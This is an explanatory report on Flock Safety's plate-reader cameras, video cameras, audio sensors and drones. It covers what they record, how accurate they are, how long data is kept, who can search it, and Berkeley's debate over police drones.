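# Where Flock Safety camera and drone data goes: police and private users

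## What Flock Safety sells, and what BGR reported in June 2026

Flock Safety is a surveillance company based in Atlanta, Georgia. It leases cameras, audio sensors and drones to police departments, businesses and residents' associations across the United States, and sells software for searching what the devices record. Its core product is the plate reader, a camera that reads the number plate of each passing vehicle. Police use the records to find stolen cars, suspects and missing people. Critics object that the records also show everyone else's movements, and that officers can usually search them without a warrant.

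On 15 June 2026 the technology site BGR published Alec Hively's *Flock Cameras Are Tracking More Than License Plates* (2026), a guide to where these records go. It is a good introduction to the product range for someone who has only heard of the cameras. But it is short and written for a general audience, and it has little detail on how long the records last or what customers other than the police can do with them.

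### From a passing car to an alert

When a car drives past a plate reader, the camera photographs it and software turns the image of the plate into text. The system stores the picture and text with the time and place, in a record called a plate read. Flock's software adds a vehicle signature, which is the set of features other than the plate that set the car apart, such as make, colour or a dent.

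The system then compares the plate with a hotlist, a list of wanted or stolen plates. Hotlists include the FBI's national file of stolen vehicles and the public notices US authorities issue for missing children and missing elderly people, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals. Customers can add their own lists. If the plate is on a list, officers get an alert. It can arrive by text message, email or app, according to Flock Safety's *Get Started with Flock Today*.

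Flock's database also stores plate reads from cars that match nothing and set off no alert, and most of the controversy is about these records. Cox (2026) explains in *Flock to Layoff More Than a Quarter of Staff* that Flock makes them available to police as a timestamped history of a car's movements, and so of its driver's. Departments around the country contribute to and search a national database, which Cox describes as one of the main attractions for police and also Flock's most controversial feature.

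Stored reads let police search for a car when they have no plate number to put on a hotlist. In the hunt for the gunman who attacked Brown University in December 2025, police had a tip about a grey Nissan with Florida plates. *Meet Flock, the $8 billion startup backed by a16z and Tiger* (Gioino, 2026) reports that officers in Providence searched for that description across more than 70 Flock cameras holding 30 days of history, and found that the car had passed 14 times since 1 December. They got the plate number from the images and used it to identify a rental company. In less than a week, police had traced the man to a storage unit in New Hampshire.

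### The company and its size

Garrett Langley, an electrical engineer in the Atlanta area, started Flock in 2017 with two former colleagues, Matt Feury and Paige Todd, after a string of local break-ins. According to one of their investors, cited by Gioino, they built the first prototype at Langley's kitchen table in three weeks. Their earliest customers were the residents' associations that run many American housing developments. After four years, these associations still made up more than 40% of the business, and police contracts came to dominate only later. Private customers have therefore been part of the design from the start, and in its Y Combinator profile, *Flock Safety*, the company still promises a system through which "private communities and law enforcement" work together.

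Flock owns the devices and charges customers a subscription. According to Flock Safety's *Get Started with Flock*, the fee covers hardware, permits, installation, maintenance and training, so a small town or a housing development can run cameras without technical staff. Flock now sells to many kinds of buyers. Its website, where it posted *An Important Update on Our Team* in December 2026, has separate sales pages for customers including prisons, campuses, parks, places of worship, hospitals, banks, hotels and builders. Gioino reports that annual recurring revenue was more than $500 million in the first half of 2026 and that over half of new revenue came from products other than plate readers.

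Published counts of how many communities have Flock cameras disagree. Hively, in BGR, reported more than 12,000, while Flock stated a little over 6,000 in July 2026. Flock gave the Washington Post the same number in August, along with more than 120,000 cameras and roughly 20 billion plate reads a month. The campaign group Young Americans for Liberty reprints those figures. Later in August, Gioino reported more than 5,000 communities in 49 states.

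BGR's figure of 12,000 may be the sum of three numbers Flock Safety gives in *The Power of Connected Intelligence*: more than 6,000 communities, 5,000 police agencies and over 1,000 businesses. This is a guess, because Hively gives no source for the figure. If it is right, BGR counted many towns twice, once as a community and once as a police department. The better figure is 6,000, because Flock has every reason to state its reach generously and still claims only half of what BGR reported.

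Outside evidence supports the camera count. SlashGear's *How Many Flock Cameras Are In The US?* (2026) reports that by 20 August, volunteers for the DeFlock project had mapped 133,607 plate readers by hand, about 110,000 of them Flock's. A volunteer map will miss some, so a true figure near 120,000 is plausible. The comparison is not exact, because the map covers plate readers and Flock's total may include ordinary video cameras.

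No outside count exists for the 20 billion monthly plate reads, but the figure is plausible for a mix of main roads and quiet entrances to housing estates. Across 120,000 cameras, it averages about 5,500 reads per camera per day, or one every 15 or 16 seconds.

### What the BGR article covers

Hively's main claim, stated in the title, is that the cameras record more than licence plates. The software creates vehicle signatures detailed enough to include aftermarket wheels or a roof rack, and it creates them for bicycles too. Drivers and pedestrians also appear in the images. Flock markets "people detection" to police and private customers but denies that its plate readers recognise faces or identify anyone.

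Flock also sells drones and an audio sensor. A drone can fly from its dock to the coordinates of an emergency call or a plate reader alert and stream video back, which police call "drone as first responder". The audio sensor, Raven, listens for gunshots, crashes, fireworks and street racing. Flock at one point advertised Raven with a picture of an alert for "screaming", then changed the word to "distress". The company dropped that feature in July 2026, a month after BGR's article came out, so the article's description of it is out of date.

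BGR describes four pieces of software that bring the records together:

- FreeForm searches images by a description in ordinary words, such as "woman with red handbag".
- Flock911 puts the audio, location and transcript of an emergency call beside the feeds from cameras and sensors.
- FlockOS shows plate reads, video, audio alerts and drone feeds on one dashboard.
- Nova joins camera data to a police department's own files, including dispatch and jail records, and to public records and material from open sources.

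Nova matters most for tracing where the data goes because it can put a plate read next to a jail record or a crime report. This can turn information about a car into information about a named person.

Flock maintains that its search tools "cannot" be used to "track people or vehicles over time". Hively remarks only that this could raise some eyebrows, and does not point out that it is in tension with a testimonial from Flock's website quoted two sections later. In the testimonial, a police major describes how officers using FlockOS watched suspects' vehicles come into view and "tracked them across the city". Flock may mean tracking in a narrower sense, such as continuous pursuit of one target by one camera. Even so, the major's account is the better guide to what a customer can do with the whole system.

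The article lists the safeguards Flock advertises. The company keeps an audit log of every search, and users have to enter a public-safety reason. Customers can turn on filters that block searches the law or their own policy forbids, and in some states Flock sets these filters automatically. A department can also publish a transparency portal, a web page about its use of the system, but is not required to.

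The evidence of abuse comes from other investigations and varies in strength. The Institute for Justice, a public-interest law firm, has collected cases of officers who used plate readers to stalk women, colleagues and acquaintances. Flock's auditing tools exposed only a small fraction of these cases. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, found racial slurs in search terms and hundreds of searches aimed at protesters and activist groups. It also found that Texas sheriff's deputies had searched for a woman they suspected of having had an abortion, under the pretence of a missing-person case. The news site 404 Media reported in May 2025 that local police had run more than 4,000 searches for federal authorities. These findings rest largely on records of what officers typed or did.

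The evidence on race and traffic stops is weaker. Activists in Oak Park, Illinois, claim that 84% of local Flock-related stops targeted Black drivers and that 40% of stops were mistakes. The 84% figure is hard to interpret because Hively does not give the share of Black drivers in local traffic. In a Christopher Newport University study of camera placement, not stops, researchers found that the locations of cameras in the Hampton Roads area of Virginia followed lines of race and income.

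Hively objects that too many of the safeguards depend on customers policing themselves. An officer who wants to look up a former girlfriend can type a false reason, and no one will catch the lie unless they read the log and doubt the reason. That seems right, and Flock has since conceded part of it. Axios' *Behind the massive blowback against Flock cameras* (2026) reported that Flock made misuse-detection software mandatory for all customers in August 2026.

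### What the article leaves out

The largest omission in BGR's article on where the data goes is how long the data is kept. The article gives no retention period for plate reads, video or drone footage, and gives limits only for audio. Raven records a three-second clip when it detects an event, and Flock claims that the device holds no more than 50 seconds of audio at a time.

Yet the stalking cases depend on plate reads. An officer can work out where someone sleeps, works and worships from 30 days of reads, but mostly not from two. According to Gioino, Flock's standard retention period is 30 days, and in August 2026 it began recommending a default of seven, but each customer's contract sets the actual period.

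The article also says little about what private customers can search. BGR's one-line summary mentions searchable databases "for law enforcement and private users", but the section on software covers only police. Hively lists schools, businesses, residential communities and places of worship as buyers and mentions that customers choose their own sharing settings. The article does not explain whether the board of a residents' association can search for a neighbour's car, or whether police can search the association's cameras. Its only example of a link between household cameras and Flock is a partnership with the doorbell company Ring, which the two firms cancelled.

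Hively also doesn't discuss the contracts, which determine who owns the records and what Flock may do with them. A smaller problem is that BGR's $7.5 billion valuation of the company was already out of date at publication. That figure came from a March 2025 funding round. In April 2026, investors valued Flock at $8.3 billion, according to Gioino, or $8.4 billion, according to Primack (2026) in *Flock is laying off 28% of its staff*.

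### The company since June

Cities were already leaving Flock when Hively wrote, and many more left over the summer. The San Francisco Standard, cited by Gioino, found 82 Flock contracts that ended between August 2021 and May 2026, 39 of them in the final five months of that period. TechSpot's *Cities are dropping Flock's surveillance cameras at a record pace* (2026) cites the Oakland group Secure Justice, which counted 90 cities and counties that left in August alone and 214 since 2021. A longer list from the Institute for Justice (2026) has 284 entries, but it covers every maker of plate readers and leaves out places that only changed supplier, such as Denver, which replaced Flock with its competitor Axon. In November San Diego's council voted unanimously to shut off its Flock cameras, according to *San Diego Ends Flock Contract* (2026) on the campaign site DeFlock The USA.

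Langley told Fortune in August that Flock's customer base was growing at ten times the rate of its losses, but he gave no numbers. That could have been true, since 214 departures over five years are under 4% of 6,000 communities. But growth in 2026 fell short of the company's expectations, according to ABC News' *Flock Safety cuts 28% of workforce, vows new safeguards* (2026). Voluntary departures in October reduced the staff by 18%, and on 2 December Flock announced that it would cut another 28%, or 391 of 1,409 jobs. About 1,000 people remain, roughly as many as in 2024, when Flock had some 3,000 police agencies as customers, compared with 5,000 now. The company now calls drones its fastest-growing product line. It has also promised a new product against misuse of its plate readers within weeks, but has not explained how it will work.

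## What the fixed cameras record about vehicles and people

### One car, from photograph to alert

The website CEHRP (2022) took apart an older Flock plate reader and found that a motion sensor triggers the camera, so people and bicycles will probably set it off as well as cars. A plate reader takes roughly six to 12 still images of each passing vehicle, according to a ZDNET guide that the blog beSpacific quotes.

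Software then finds and reads the plate. Basic character recognition outputs whatever letters and digits it can make out. Flock's chief executive, Langley (2026), writes in *Flock Updates Privacy, Accountability, Security, and Transparency Safeguards* that Flock goes further by using machine-learning models trained on the plate designs of all 50 states, including those with stacked or undersized characters. The company retrains these models every week. The software also gives each plate read a confidence score, an estimate of how likely the text is to be right.

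The system adds the vehicle signature, the time and the camera's location. According to Flock Safety's *License Plate Reader Policy*, the camera stores the data "briefly" and then transfers it to Amazon's government cloud.

Cameras may keep images for longer than "briefly" suggests. *Hackers Stole Flock's Camera Software* (Cox, 2026) reported in September 2026 that a group of hackers had extracted the software from a Flock camera. They also found 27,321 video clips and 1.6 million images, according to TechSpot's *Hackers stole a Flock camera and found 27,321 video clips* (2026). If this was an ordinary plate reader taking six to 12 images per vehicle, the images cover between 130,000 and 270,000 passing vehicles. At the average of 5,500 plate reads a day, a camera would need 24 to 48 days to collect that many. This is a rough estimate, since the images may include duplicates and cropped copies.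 The video clips are more surprising, because the City of Bloomington, Illinois, tells residents that the cameras take still images.

The system compares each plate and its issuing state with the hotlists, filters out low-confidence reads, and sends the remaining matches to officers as alerts. Flock's definition of an alert also includes matches based on a vehicle's characteristics instead of its plate.

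An officer makes the final check. Langley wrote that officers should visually confirm the plate before acting and that no stop should rest on an unverified alert, but the software cannot make officers check the plate.

### What a plate read contains

Flock's policy lists eight things that the system collects or stores:

- an image of the plate
- an image of the vehicle
- vehicle characteristics, such as colour and make
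- the plate number
- the state that issued the plate
- the date
- the time
- the location of the camera

ZDNET's guide adds the direction of travel.

None of these fields holds a name. Lieberman (2026), in *How an Automatic License Plate Recognition System Works*, a guide on Flock's website, says the data is not tied to names, dates of birth, Social Security numbers or addresses. Bloomington tells residents that a plate read is not personally identifiable information, because the camera does not record who is driving or riding in the car.

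Plate reads are anonymous only to people who have no access to registration records. Police can use a plate number to look up the registered owner in state records. The driver may be someone else, but the owner or a member of the household is usually a good first guess.

The vehicle signature includes make, colour and dents, and a Flock Safety sales sheet also lists decals and bumper stickers. The software records whether a plate is temporary, missing, covered or only partly visible. A bumper sticker can reveal more about the driver than a dent or a toolbox does, such as how they vote or where they worship, and it is searchable in the same way as a dent.

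The stored image also contains things that fit none of the eight fields. Jalopnik's *Surprise, Surprise* quotes one of Flock's examples of a FreeForm search, "red pickup truck with a dog in the bed". The dog is not a feature of the truck, and if software can find it, it can find other things in the picture, including people.

### People in the pictures

Flock says its cameras focus on vehicles. According to Flock Safety's *What Do Flock Cameras Actually Capture?* (2026), the cameras do not use facial recognition and are "not designed to search for people, scan faces, or track individuals".

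This statement concerns plate readers, which the company calls "Flock cameras" on that page. It describes the cameras' purpose and does not rule out people appearing in the images. A camera that photographs a car from the front can also capture the driver and a pedestrian on the pavement behind the car. Police in Roseville, California, set their cameras to capture only the backs of vehicles, partly to keep faces out of the images. Bloomington therefore promises too much when it says that Flock "will never include" footage of pedestrians.

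Police also use Flock to search for people. 404 Media's *How Cops Use Flock to Track People, Not Cars* found that departments had used FreeForm at least hundreds of times to look for specific people, with descriptions such as "person on skateboard". Some descriptions included the person's race or signs of their political affiliation. A single search could cover many hundreds of cameras. Flock's network includes video cameras as well as plate readers, so these searches do not show how often plate readers record pedestrians.

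Flock denies using facial recognition, which measures a face and compares it with stored faces to identify the person. It does sell people detection, which only establishes that there is a person in the picture, and perhaps what they are wearing. According to 404 Media's *Flock Uses Overseas Gig Workers to Build Its Surveillance AI*, the company's software automatically detects people and their clothing, and a Flock patent mentions "race". The patent is weaker evidence, because companies patent many things they never build.

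For someone walking past a camera, the difference between being found by appearance and being identified by name is smaller than it sounds. An officer with a witness's description of a man in an orange vest only needs a picture of him with a time and place, and can work out his name later.

### Video cameras that turn, zoom and follow

Many customers have both plate readers and video cameras. The police department in Addison, Texas, uses 65 plate readers and 20 video cameras from Flock, according to its *Flock Safety FAQs*. Flock's fixed video models record constantly. Its Condor models can also pan, tilt and zoom, automatically or under an operator's control.

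One Flock model has two lenses and records a wide view and a close-up at the same time, whereas a camera normally loses the wide view when it zooms in. Flock Safety's *Solar-Powered Condor PTZ* (2025) gives the wide view as 90 degrees and the zoomed view as 5 degrees, so the close-up lens uses its full resolution on about an eighteenth of the scene's width. The camera runs on solar power, so it can be installed where there is no mains electricity, such as in a park or along a footpath.

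Two software features let the cameras work without an operator. Flock Safety's *New AI Video Analytics Features* (2024) describes Guardian Mode, in which a Condor camera finds people and vehicles in its field of view, zooms in and captures detailed images around the clock. In Flock's demonstration, the camera zooms in on a man as he gets out of one car, steals something from another and returns to his own. The second feature, People Detection Alerts, sends a text message, email or app notification when someone enters a restricted area at the wrong time. Businesses can buy both features. A warehouse can therefore get alerts about people much as police get alerts about stolen cars, but its alerts don't rely on a hotlist, so anyone who enters the restricted area at the wrong time will trigger one.

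Flock advertises Guardian Mode as a way to "Follow Movements Automatically", but says directly below that the system "captures fixed points in time, not continuous tracking". These descriptions conflict unless following someone's movements does not count as tracking them.

Reporters have watched through the cameras because Flock left at least 60 Condor feeds open to anyone on the internet. 404 Media's *Flock Exposed Its AI-Powered Cameras to the Internet. We Tracked Ourselves* describes a Condor in Brookhaven, Georgia, that zoomed in on a man rollerblading along a bike path and tracked him. Minutes later he appeared on another Condor further down the path. When he stopped under one of the cameras, the picture was sharp enough to show that he was watching rollerblading videos on his phone. Other cameras filmed children on a swing and followed a man through a department store's car park.

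The rollerblader episode shows that one camera can follow a person by itself, and that a human viewer can easily link that person's appearances on different cameras. It does not prove that Flock's software follows a person from one camera to the next, because the reporters linked the rollerblader's two appearances themselves.

Benn Jordan, a YouTuber and technologist who discovered the open feeds, identified specific people in the same footage using open-source investigation tools. Flock says its plate readers do not recognise faces. That may be entirely true, but if a Condor camera records a clear picture of a pedestrian, someone else could still identify them.

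### The sensor that listens

Flock denies that its audio sensor, Raven, is an eavesdropping tool. The company says Raven sends an alert and saves a clip only when it detects particular sounds, such as gunfire.

The list of triggers can grow, however. BGR noted that Flock advertises an "expanding sound library" that it continually trains to recognise new sounds. Flock announced one such addition, the "distress" feature, in October 2025 and abandoned it the following July after a public backlash. A town that leases Raven to detect gunshots could still have the same device detect other sounds later.

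### How often the plate readers are wrong

Lieberman gives three accuracy figures for Flock's plate readers: over 98% for capturing plates, over 96% for recognizing characters and over 97% for identifying the plate's state. If the system got the state wrong in 3% of its 20 billion monthly plate reads, it would make 600 million such errors a month.

The 96% figure refers to single characters in optimal conditions, according to a Business Insider investigation quoted in Techdirt's *California Town Says Flock Cameras Misread License Plates 71% Of The Time* (2026). A standard California plate has seven characters. If the software reads each one correctly 96% of the time and the errors are independent, it reads about 75% of whole plates correctly (0.96⁷). Errors probably cluster in the worst pictures, so the share of fully correct plates should be higher. But a single wrong character can make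 an ordinary car's plate match a stolen car's.

The best outside evidence comes from Roseville, California, where police reviewed the alerts for stolen or felony vehicles that Flock sent them in 2023 and 2024. Of 1,427 alerts, 1,011 (71%) were misreads and 416 were correct, according to the Roseville Police Department. TechSpot's *One California town found Flock's license plate cameras were wrong* (2026) reports that the cameras read a 9 on one driver's plate as an 8 at least six times. Blurry images, trees and plate frames make such misreads more likely.

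The department points out that 71% is the share of alerts that were wrong, not the share of plates the cameras misread. Very few cars on the road are stolen, so even a low misread rate can produce more false alerts than true ones. Suppose a million cars pass and 20 of them are on a hotlist. If the software misreads 5% of plates, it makes 50,000 errors. If one error in 1,000 happens to match a wanted plate, officers get 50 false alerts and about 20 true ones, so 71% of the alerts are wrong. These inputs are invented, but they show how a reader that gets 95% of plates right could produce Roseville's result.

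Roseville's police also complained that the system missed some cars altogether. In emails that Business Insider obtained, supervisors documented repeated missed reads and "blatant misreads", according to Carscoops (2026). A Flock product manager replied that he was "writing code as we speak" and building tools to detect missed cars automatically. Missed reads affect searches as well as alerts, since an officer who finds no record of a car may wrongly conclude that it was never there.

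#### Flock's reply

Flock does not dispute that Roseville had problems. A spokeswoman called it a "particularly unique deployment", with older hardware and cameras mounted higher and further from traffic than the company usually recommends. Flock also cited the cameras' rear-only view. The company said performance had since improved significantly, but the police department disputed this.

Height, distance and old hardware are plausible causes because they leave fewer or blurrier pixels for each character. The rear-only view is a weaker explanation. Cars in Georgia, where Flock has its headquarters, have only a rear plate, so plate readers there have to read it from behind.

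Langley wrote in August 2026 that reads with low confidence scores never go out as alerts. If that filter was already running in 2023 and 2024, more than a thousand misread plates in Roseville scored high enough to pass it. If Flock added or tightened the filter later, Roseville's results may be a poor guide to the cameras it installs today.

#### Nine errors in a million

Langley says people report fewer than nine errors for every million alerts. At that rate, it would take more than 112 million alerts to produce the 1,011 errors that police found among Roseville's 1,427 alerts.

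Most of that gap must come from how the errors were counted, because bad hardware cannot explain one so large. Roseville's police went through the alerts and counted every misread, while Flock counts only "human-reported" errors. An officer who gets an alert, sees that the plate is wrong and drives on has no strong reason to file a report.

The number of alerts in a large city makes thorough reporting even less likely. Oakland's cameras produced more than 1.09 million alerts in 2025, over 620,000 of them for stolen vehicles or plates, according to Guessing Headlights' *Oakland Police Swamped by Over One Million Camera Alerts*, which cites a police report. That is about 1,700 stolen-vehicle alerts a day, compared with an average of two in Roseville. Oakland's officers reportedly left some of these alerts switched off because there were too many. It is hard to believe that they would check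 every alert and report each mistake to Flock, or that Oakland had fewer than ten errors that year.

Nine in a million is a complaint rate, so it is not good evidence of accuracy. The 71% is an actual error rate, but it comes only from Roseville, which had an unusual setup and equipment that is now several years old. The national error rate is very likely far above Flock's figure and may be well below Roseville's. Flock could narrow the range by taking a random sample of recent alerts from a few dozen cities and having an outside firm compare each image with the text.

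### When a wrong alert becomes a stop

None of Roseville's 1,011 misreads led to a stop or an arrest, because the department's procedure requires dispatchers and officers to verify each alert. A dispatcher compares the image with the hotlist plate, then asks the agency that listed the car whether it is still wanted. Officers who find the car must check its plate themselves and read it back to dispatch. California does not require this verification, according to TechSpot. The procedure is much easier to follow with two alerts a day than with 1,700.

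In June 2026, police in Plymouth, Minnesota, detained a motoring journalist and his wife in a shop's car park after tracking him for days, according to the Institute for Justice (2026). He was driving a Range Rover on loan for a review. Police in Nebraska pulled over another motoring journalist in a Range Rover test car the same month.

The cause was a partial match. According to an explanation quoted in Schneier (2026), *On Flock License Plate Tracking Cameras*, the hotlist entry was 34 DTM, while the test car's plate was 34 10 DTM, with the 10 in smaller digits. The alert would have gone out even if the 10 had been full size, because police sometimes have only part of a plate and want alerts on partial matches. Officers are supposed to notice the extra digits.

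This makes the error harder to classify. The software found the characters police had asked for, so in one sense it worked as intended, and better character recognition would not have prevented the alert. After a story about the wrongful stop of a motoring journalist, Langley replied that an alert is "a lead, not a conclusion". That is sound advice to officers, but Flock also chose to send alerts on incomplete matches, knowing that some would be for the wrong car.

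An officer can confirm that a plate matches the alert and still stop the wrong person, because the hotlist itself may be wrong. In Los Angeles, an internal police audit found that officers had pulled over 161 innocent people in two months after plate reader alerts. TechSpot reports that the main cause was outdated or inaccurate data from other jurisdictions. Roseville's call to the agency that listed the car catches this kind of mistake.

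A vehicle description can also point to the wrong car, because many cars share it. 404 Media's *LAPD Regularly Pulled Over Innocent People* mentions an innocent woman who drove a black Dodge Durango and spent 13 days in jail after police investigating a fatal hit-and-run searched Flock for that kind of car.

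## What the drones record and where their footage goes

An operator can send a drone to look at something miles away, while a fixed camera records only what passes in front of it. Flock entered the drone business in October 2024 by buying Aerodome, which made software for flying police drones, for about $300 million, according to the trade site DroneXL (2026). At the time, much of Aerodome's work used drones from the Chinese manufacturer DJI. A year later Flock launched its own drone, the Alpha, which it designs and assembles in Atlanta. A Flock spokesperson told TechSpot that the drone system has more than 200 customers, including police departments and private companies.

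### From an emergency call to a recording

The coordinates for a drone flight can come from an emergency call, a plate reader alert or a gunshot sensor, or an operator can choose the destination manually, according to Flock Safety's *First Eyes on Scene for Safer Outcomes*. The drone waits in a climate-controlled dock, usually on the roof of a police or fire station.

During a 911 call, the drone pilot can read a live transcript. One click sends the drone along an automated path to the caller's GPS position, according to Firehouse's *Flock 911 Aerodome Prompts Drone Launches During 9-1-1 Calls*. A patrol officer can also launch and fly the drone from a phone. Flock says the drone arrives in 86 seconds on average.

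At the scene, the pilot aims and zooms the camera, and the video streams live to dispatchers and to officers on their way. Flock Safety's *Flock Aerodome Software Updates* (2025) describes Vehicle Follow, software that makes the drone and its camera trail a car after one click. The software matches the car's speed and direction, and predicts the car's path when a building or trees block the view.

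Each department decides what happens to its drone footage. Police in Commerce City, Colorado, told Denver7 that they record every flight, including training flights and demonstrations, and store the video under their own rules for digital evidence.

Flock gives conflicting accounts of whether a person has to approve a drone launch. On one page, Flock says a drone can prepare itself after a plate reader alert, and the pilot then deploys it with a click. But Flock's *Law Enforcement Drone Policy* (2025) advertises getting drones to a scene "even automatically" after plate alerts or gunshot detections.

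The version with a pilot probably describes normal practice better, because the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) requires some human oversight. Flock's contract with the City of Everett, Washington, calls for at least one pilot per drone unless the city has a waiver. With the right waiver, one pilot can control up to four drones. While the pilot attends to one, the others hover or follow automated routes, so a person may be in charge of a flight without watching it closely.

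The argument for using drones is that officers know more before they arrive. Langley gives the example of a woman near Dallas who reported a man pacing at a petrol station with what she thought was a gun. A drone got there in under a minute and showed that he was holding a lighter. Flock says its drones resolve 20% of calls without an officer having to go.

### Reading a plate from the air

The Alpha carries ordinary cameras with a 40x optical zoom, a thermal camera, low-light optics and a laser rangefinder. The thermal camera picks up body heat, so an operator can use it to find a missing hiker in the woods or follow someone in the dark.

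Flock claims the Alpha can read a number plate from 2,000 feet (about 600 metres) away, double the range its web pages give for the wider Aerodome system. DroneXL found in June 2026 that nobody outside Flock had published a test of the claim. It should be tested independently, because Flock's accuracy figures for its fixed cameras were far from what Roseville experienced.

If the claim is right, a camera with a range of 2,000 feet on a drone flying at 400 feet could read plates about 1,960 feet away along the ground, more than a third of a mile. It would look down at an angle of only about 12 degrees, which helps because plates are upright. Buildings, trees and other cars would block many of these views.

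The drones' plate-reading feature is called Inflight LPR. When the operator zooms in on a plate, the software compares it with the agency's hotlists and immediately notifies the operator of a match. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) quotes Rahul Sidhu, Flock's vice president of aviation, telling potential police customers that the drones "are flying LPR cameras as well". Not every Flock drone runs the feature. Police in Redondo Beach, California, were planning to switch it on when EFF wrote, and EFF warned that some governments may approve a drone without realising they are also approving a plate reader.

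#### Do these reads join the main database?

Flock's published descriptions do not make clear whether plate reads from drones enter the same searchable database as those from fixed cameras. Flock says that when a plate matches a hotlist, "the information flows into the Flock ecosystem". This is vague, but it means matches go further than the pilot's screen. Flock does not say in the announcement whether the system also stores drone-read plates that match nothing, as it does with plates read by fixed cameras. Flock declined to comment when EFF asked about combining drones with plate reading.

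EFF fears that a drone sent to any call will record the location of every car along its flight path. Flock's description suggests that drones record far fewer cars, because the operator has to zoom in on a plate first. A pilot might do that a few times in a flight, while a fixed camera reads thousands of plates a day.

Flock Safety's policy defines a plate reader system as automated high-speed cameras combined with software that turns images of plates into computer-readable data. A drone running Inflight LPR seems to fit that definition. If Flock applies the definition to drones, their reads would fall under the same policy as everything the fixed cameras collect, and the obvious choice would be to store them together. This is an inference, so a city considering the drones should ask Flock to state in the contract whether the system keeps plates that match nothing, and which agencies can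 search them.

### Yards, roofs and windows

McNabb (2026) points out in *Powerful Public Safety Technology Needs Powerful Guardrails* that a fixed plate reader observes vehicles passing one location, whereas a drone can move through a community and change its view. EFF adds that drones give police a view of roofs, backyards and other fenced areas that officers can't casually patrol. Drones can also see through windows.

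With Flock's Vehicle Follow feature, a single drone camera can also follow one car continuously, which counts as tracking even in the narrowest sense. Flock calls the feature "Vehicle Tracking" at one point in its announcement. It may still be one of the best uses of a police drone, because the usual alternative is a high-speed chase, which endangers everyone on the road.

Flock answers the privacy objection by saying that police drones fly only in response to calls for service, never on general patrol, and that the system logs every flight and displays it on a public dashboard. Elk Grove, California, says on its dashboard that it uses the drones to "reactively respond" to emergency calls, not to look for wrongdoing. The Alpha can fly for at most 45 minutes, and a drone that flies only to emergencies will record much less of ordinary life than a camera that watches the same road all day.

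But the promise depends on operators following it, not on a limit built into the aircraft, since Flock advertises manual launches. It also fits badly with launches on plate reader alerts, because those don't start with a call for help. If a department had as many false alerts as Roseville and sent a drone after every alert without checking the image, its drones would spend much of their time following the wrong cars.

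The law does little to enforce the promise. Langley told the All-In podcast that there is "very little state regulation" of these programmes and no federal regulation apart from air safety, so most of the limits have to come from each department's own policy.

### Berkeley's proposal

Berkeley, California, published an unusually detailed set of draft rules in March 2026, when its police asked the city council for up to $750,000 over three years for a drone-as-first-responder programme. According to the City of Berkeley's *Public Safety Technology* (2026), two DJI drones would fly from the roof of the Public Safety Building, and a Flock Alpha would replace them within two years. Staff would dispatch the drones through the FlockOS dashboard.

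According to the city, the camera would point at the horizon on the way to a call, "preventing ground recording", and turn down only on arrival. This sensible rule would keep the camera off the gardens directly below, but it would not prevent all ground recording, because the lower half of a level camera's picture still shows the ground. For example, if the camera had a vertical field of view of 50 degrees, a drone at 400 feet would record everything from about 860 feet ahead to the horizon, though without much detail unless the operator zoomed in.

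#### Where the footage would go

The drone would save its video on a hard drive or memory card, and the police would then upload it to Evidence.com, a storage service run by Flock's competitor Axon. The police don't state in the draft policies whether Flock would also keep a copy of the live stream.

The documents also differ on which recordings go to Axon. In the report to the council, the police say that all drone data would go there. Under the draft policy, footage with value as evidence goes to the evidence database, and the police "should" delete the rest within 60 days. It is unclear where the rest would be stored until then.

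In a presentation to Berkeley's police oversight board, a University of California law centre also raised concerns that the police proposal did not address where footage would be stored or what access Flock and other outside companies would have (City of Berkeley, *CLJC DFR PAB Presentation*). The March report at least names a storage location, Evidence.com.

Other police agencies could get drone footage only case by case, for an active investigation or under a warrant or court order. These limits are much stricter than those on the national lookup for plate reads, which officers at other agencies search themselves.

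The draft also limits data collection to video and flight data such as altitude. It doesn't mention plate reading, but strictly interpreted, the rule would prohibit Inflight LPR. An explicit ban would be safer, because Flock offers the feature with its drones and an officer might reasonably see it as another use of the video.

#### The oversight board's objections

Berkeley's Police Accountability Board, the city's civilian oversight body, reviewed the plan on 18 March. Its main worry, set out in *Police Accountability Board Recommendations to Council* (2026), was that police could combine the tools. From one screen, they could identify a car by its plate, pull up nearby fixed and private cameras, and send a drone to track the car. The city had assessed each tool separately, and as far as the board knew, nobody had assessed them together.

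The board wrote that this would happen "all automatically", but the police say an analyst dispatches the drone and opens the camera feeds. The board's point does not depend on full automation, because one analyst at a dashboard could do in moments what used to take several people and a helicopter.

Reviewers also disagreed about the draft's 13 permitted uses. The law centre praised them as narrow and limited to emergencies, while the board called them broad. The board has the better argument, because the list includes pilot training and lets police send a drone to a call for service, even a low-priority one, to check whether officers need to go. The second use could cover a large share of the calls a police department receives.

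The board wanted to begin with a limited trial covering dangers such as violent felonies, armed suspects, missing people and fires. A supervisor would approve launches except during urgent threats to public safety, and operators would log when each recording started and stopped. The board also asked for explicit bans on general crowd monitoring and on sweeping an area when there was no specific incident. It wanted the police to delete footage sooner, partly because a court cannot compel the city to hand over video that no longer exists.

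The drafts did not take effect that spring. In May the council extended the plate reader contract for up to a year and sent the drones and other cameras to competitive bidding, according to The Berkeley Scanner's *Berkeley extends Flock camera contract; drones postponed* (2026). The council approved the plate reader extension five to four. Only one member voted against the bidding process, in which the city would consider the drones both on their own and as part of a combined system.

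### Private security drones

In September 2025 Flock began selling a business version of its drone system, called Drone as Automated Security. Flock Safety (2025) suggests it for warehouses, hospitals, energy facilities and large shops. When a camera or audio sensor sends an alert, an operator clicks a button, and the drone flies itself to the spot and streams live and thermal video. The system also connects to plate reader alerts through FlockOS.

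The customer's own security team flies the drone, according to an MIT Technology Review article quoted by Human Progress. DRONELIFE reports that the pilots need FAA certification and that the site needs a waiver to fly the drone out of their sight. Sources disagree about how the drone launches, as they do for the police version. Flock calls the launch "operator-initiated", while the trade publication Security Informed (2025) wrote that the drones can launch automatically in response to alerts.

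The security team watches the video and can also send it live to local police, according to Particle News, a news summary site. This is a weak source for an important claim, but the claim is plausible. *Flock Can Share Driver-Surveillance Data Even When Police Departments Opt Out* (Stanley, 2025) reports that Flock already has tools for sharing live video between police agencies, citing a training video that the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) of Massachusetts obtained. Its account doesn't mention drones.

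It is unclear whether police could open a company's drone feed themselves or would have to wait for the company to send it. They could also ask for the recording afterwards, if it still exists. Flock Safety's *Flock Evidence Policy* applies the standard 30-day retention period to all customer data, not just plate reads.

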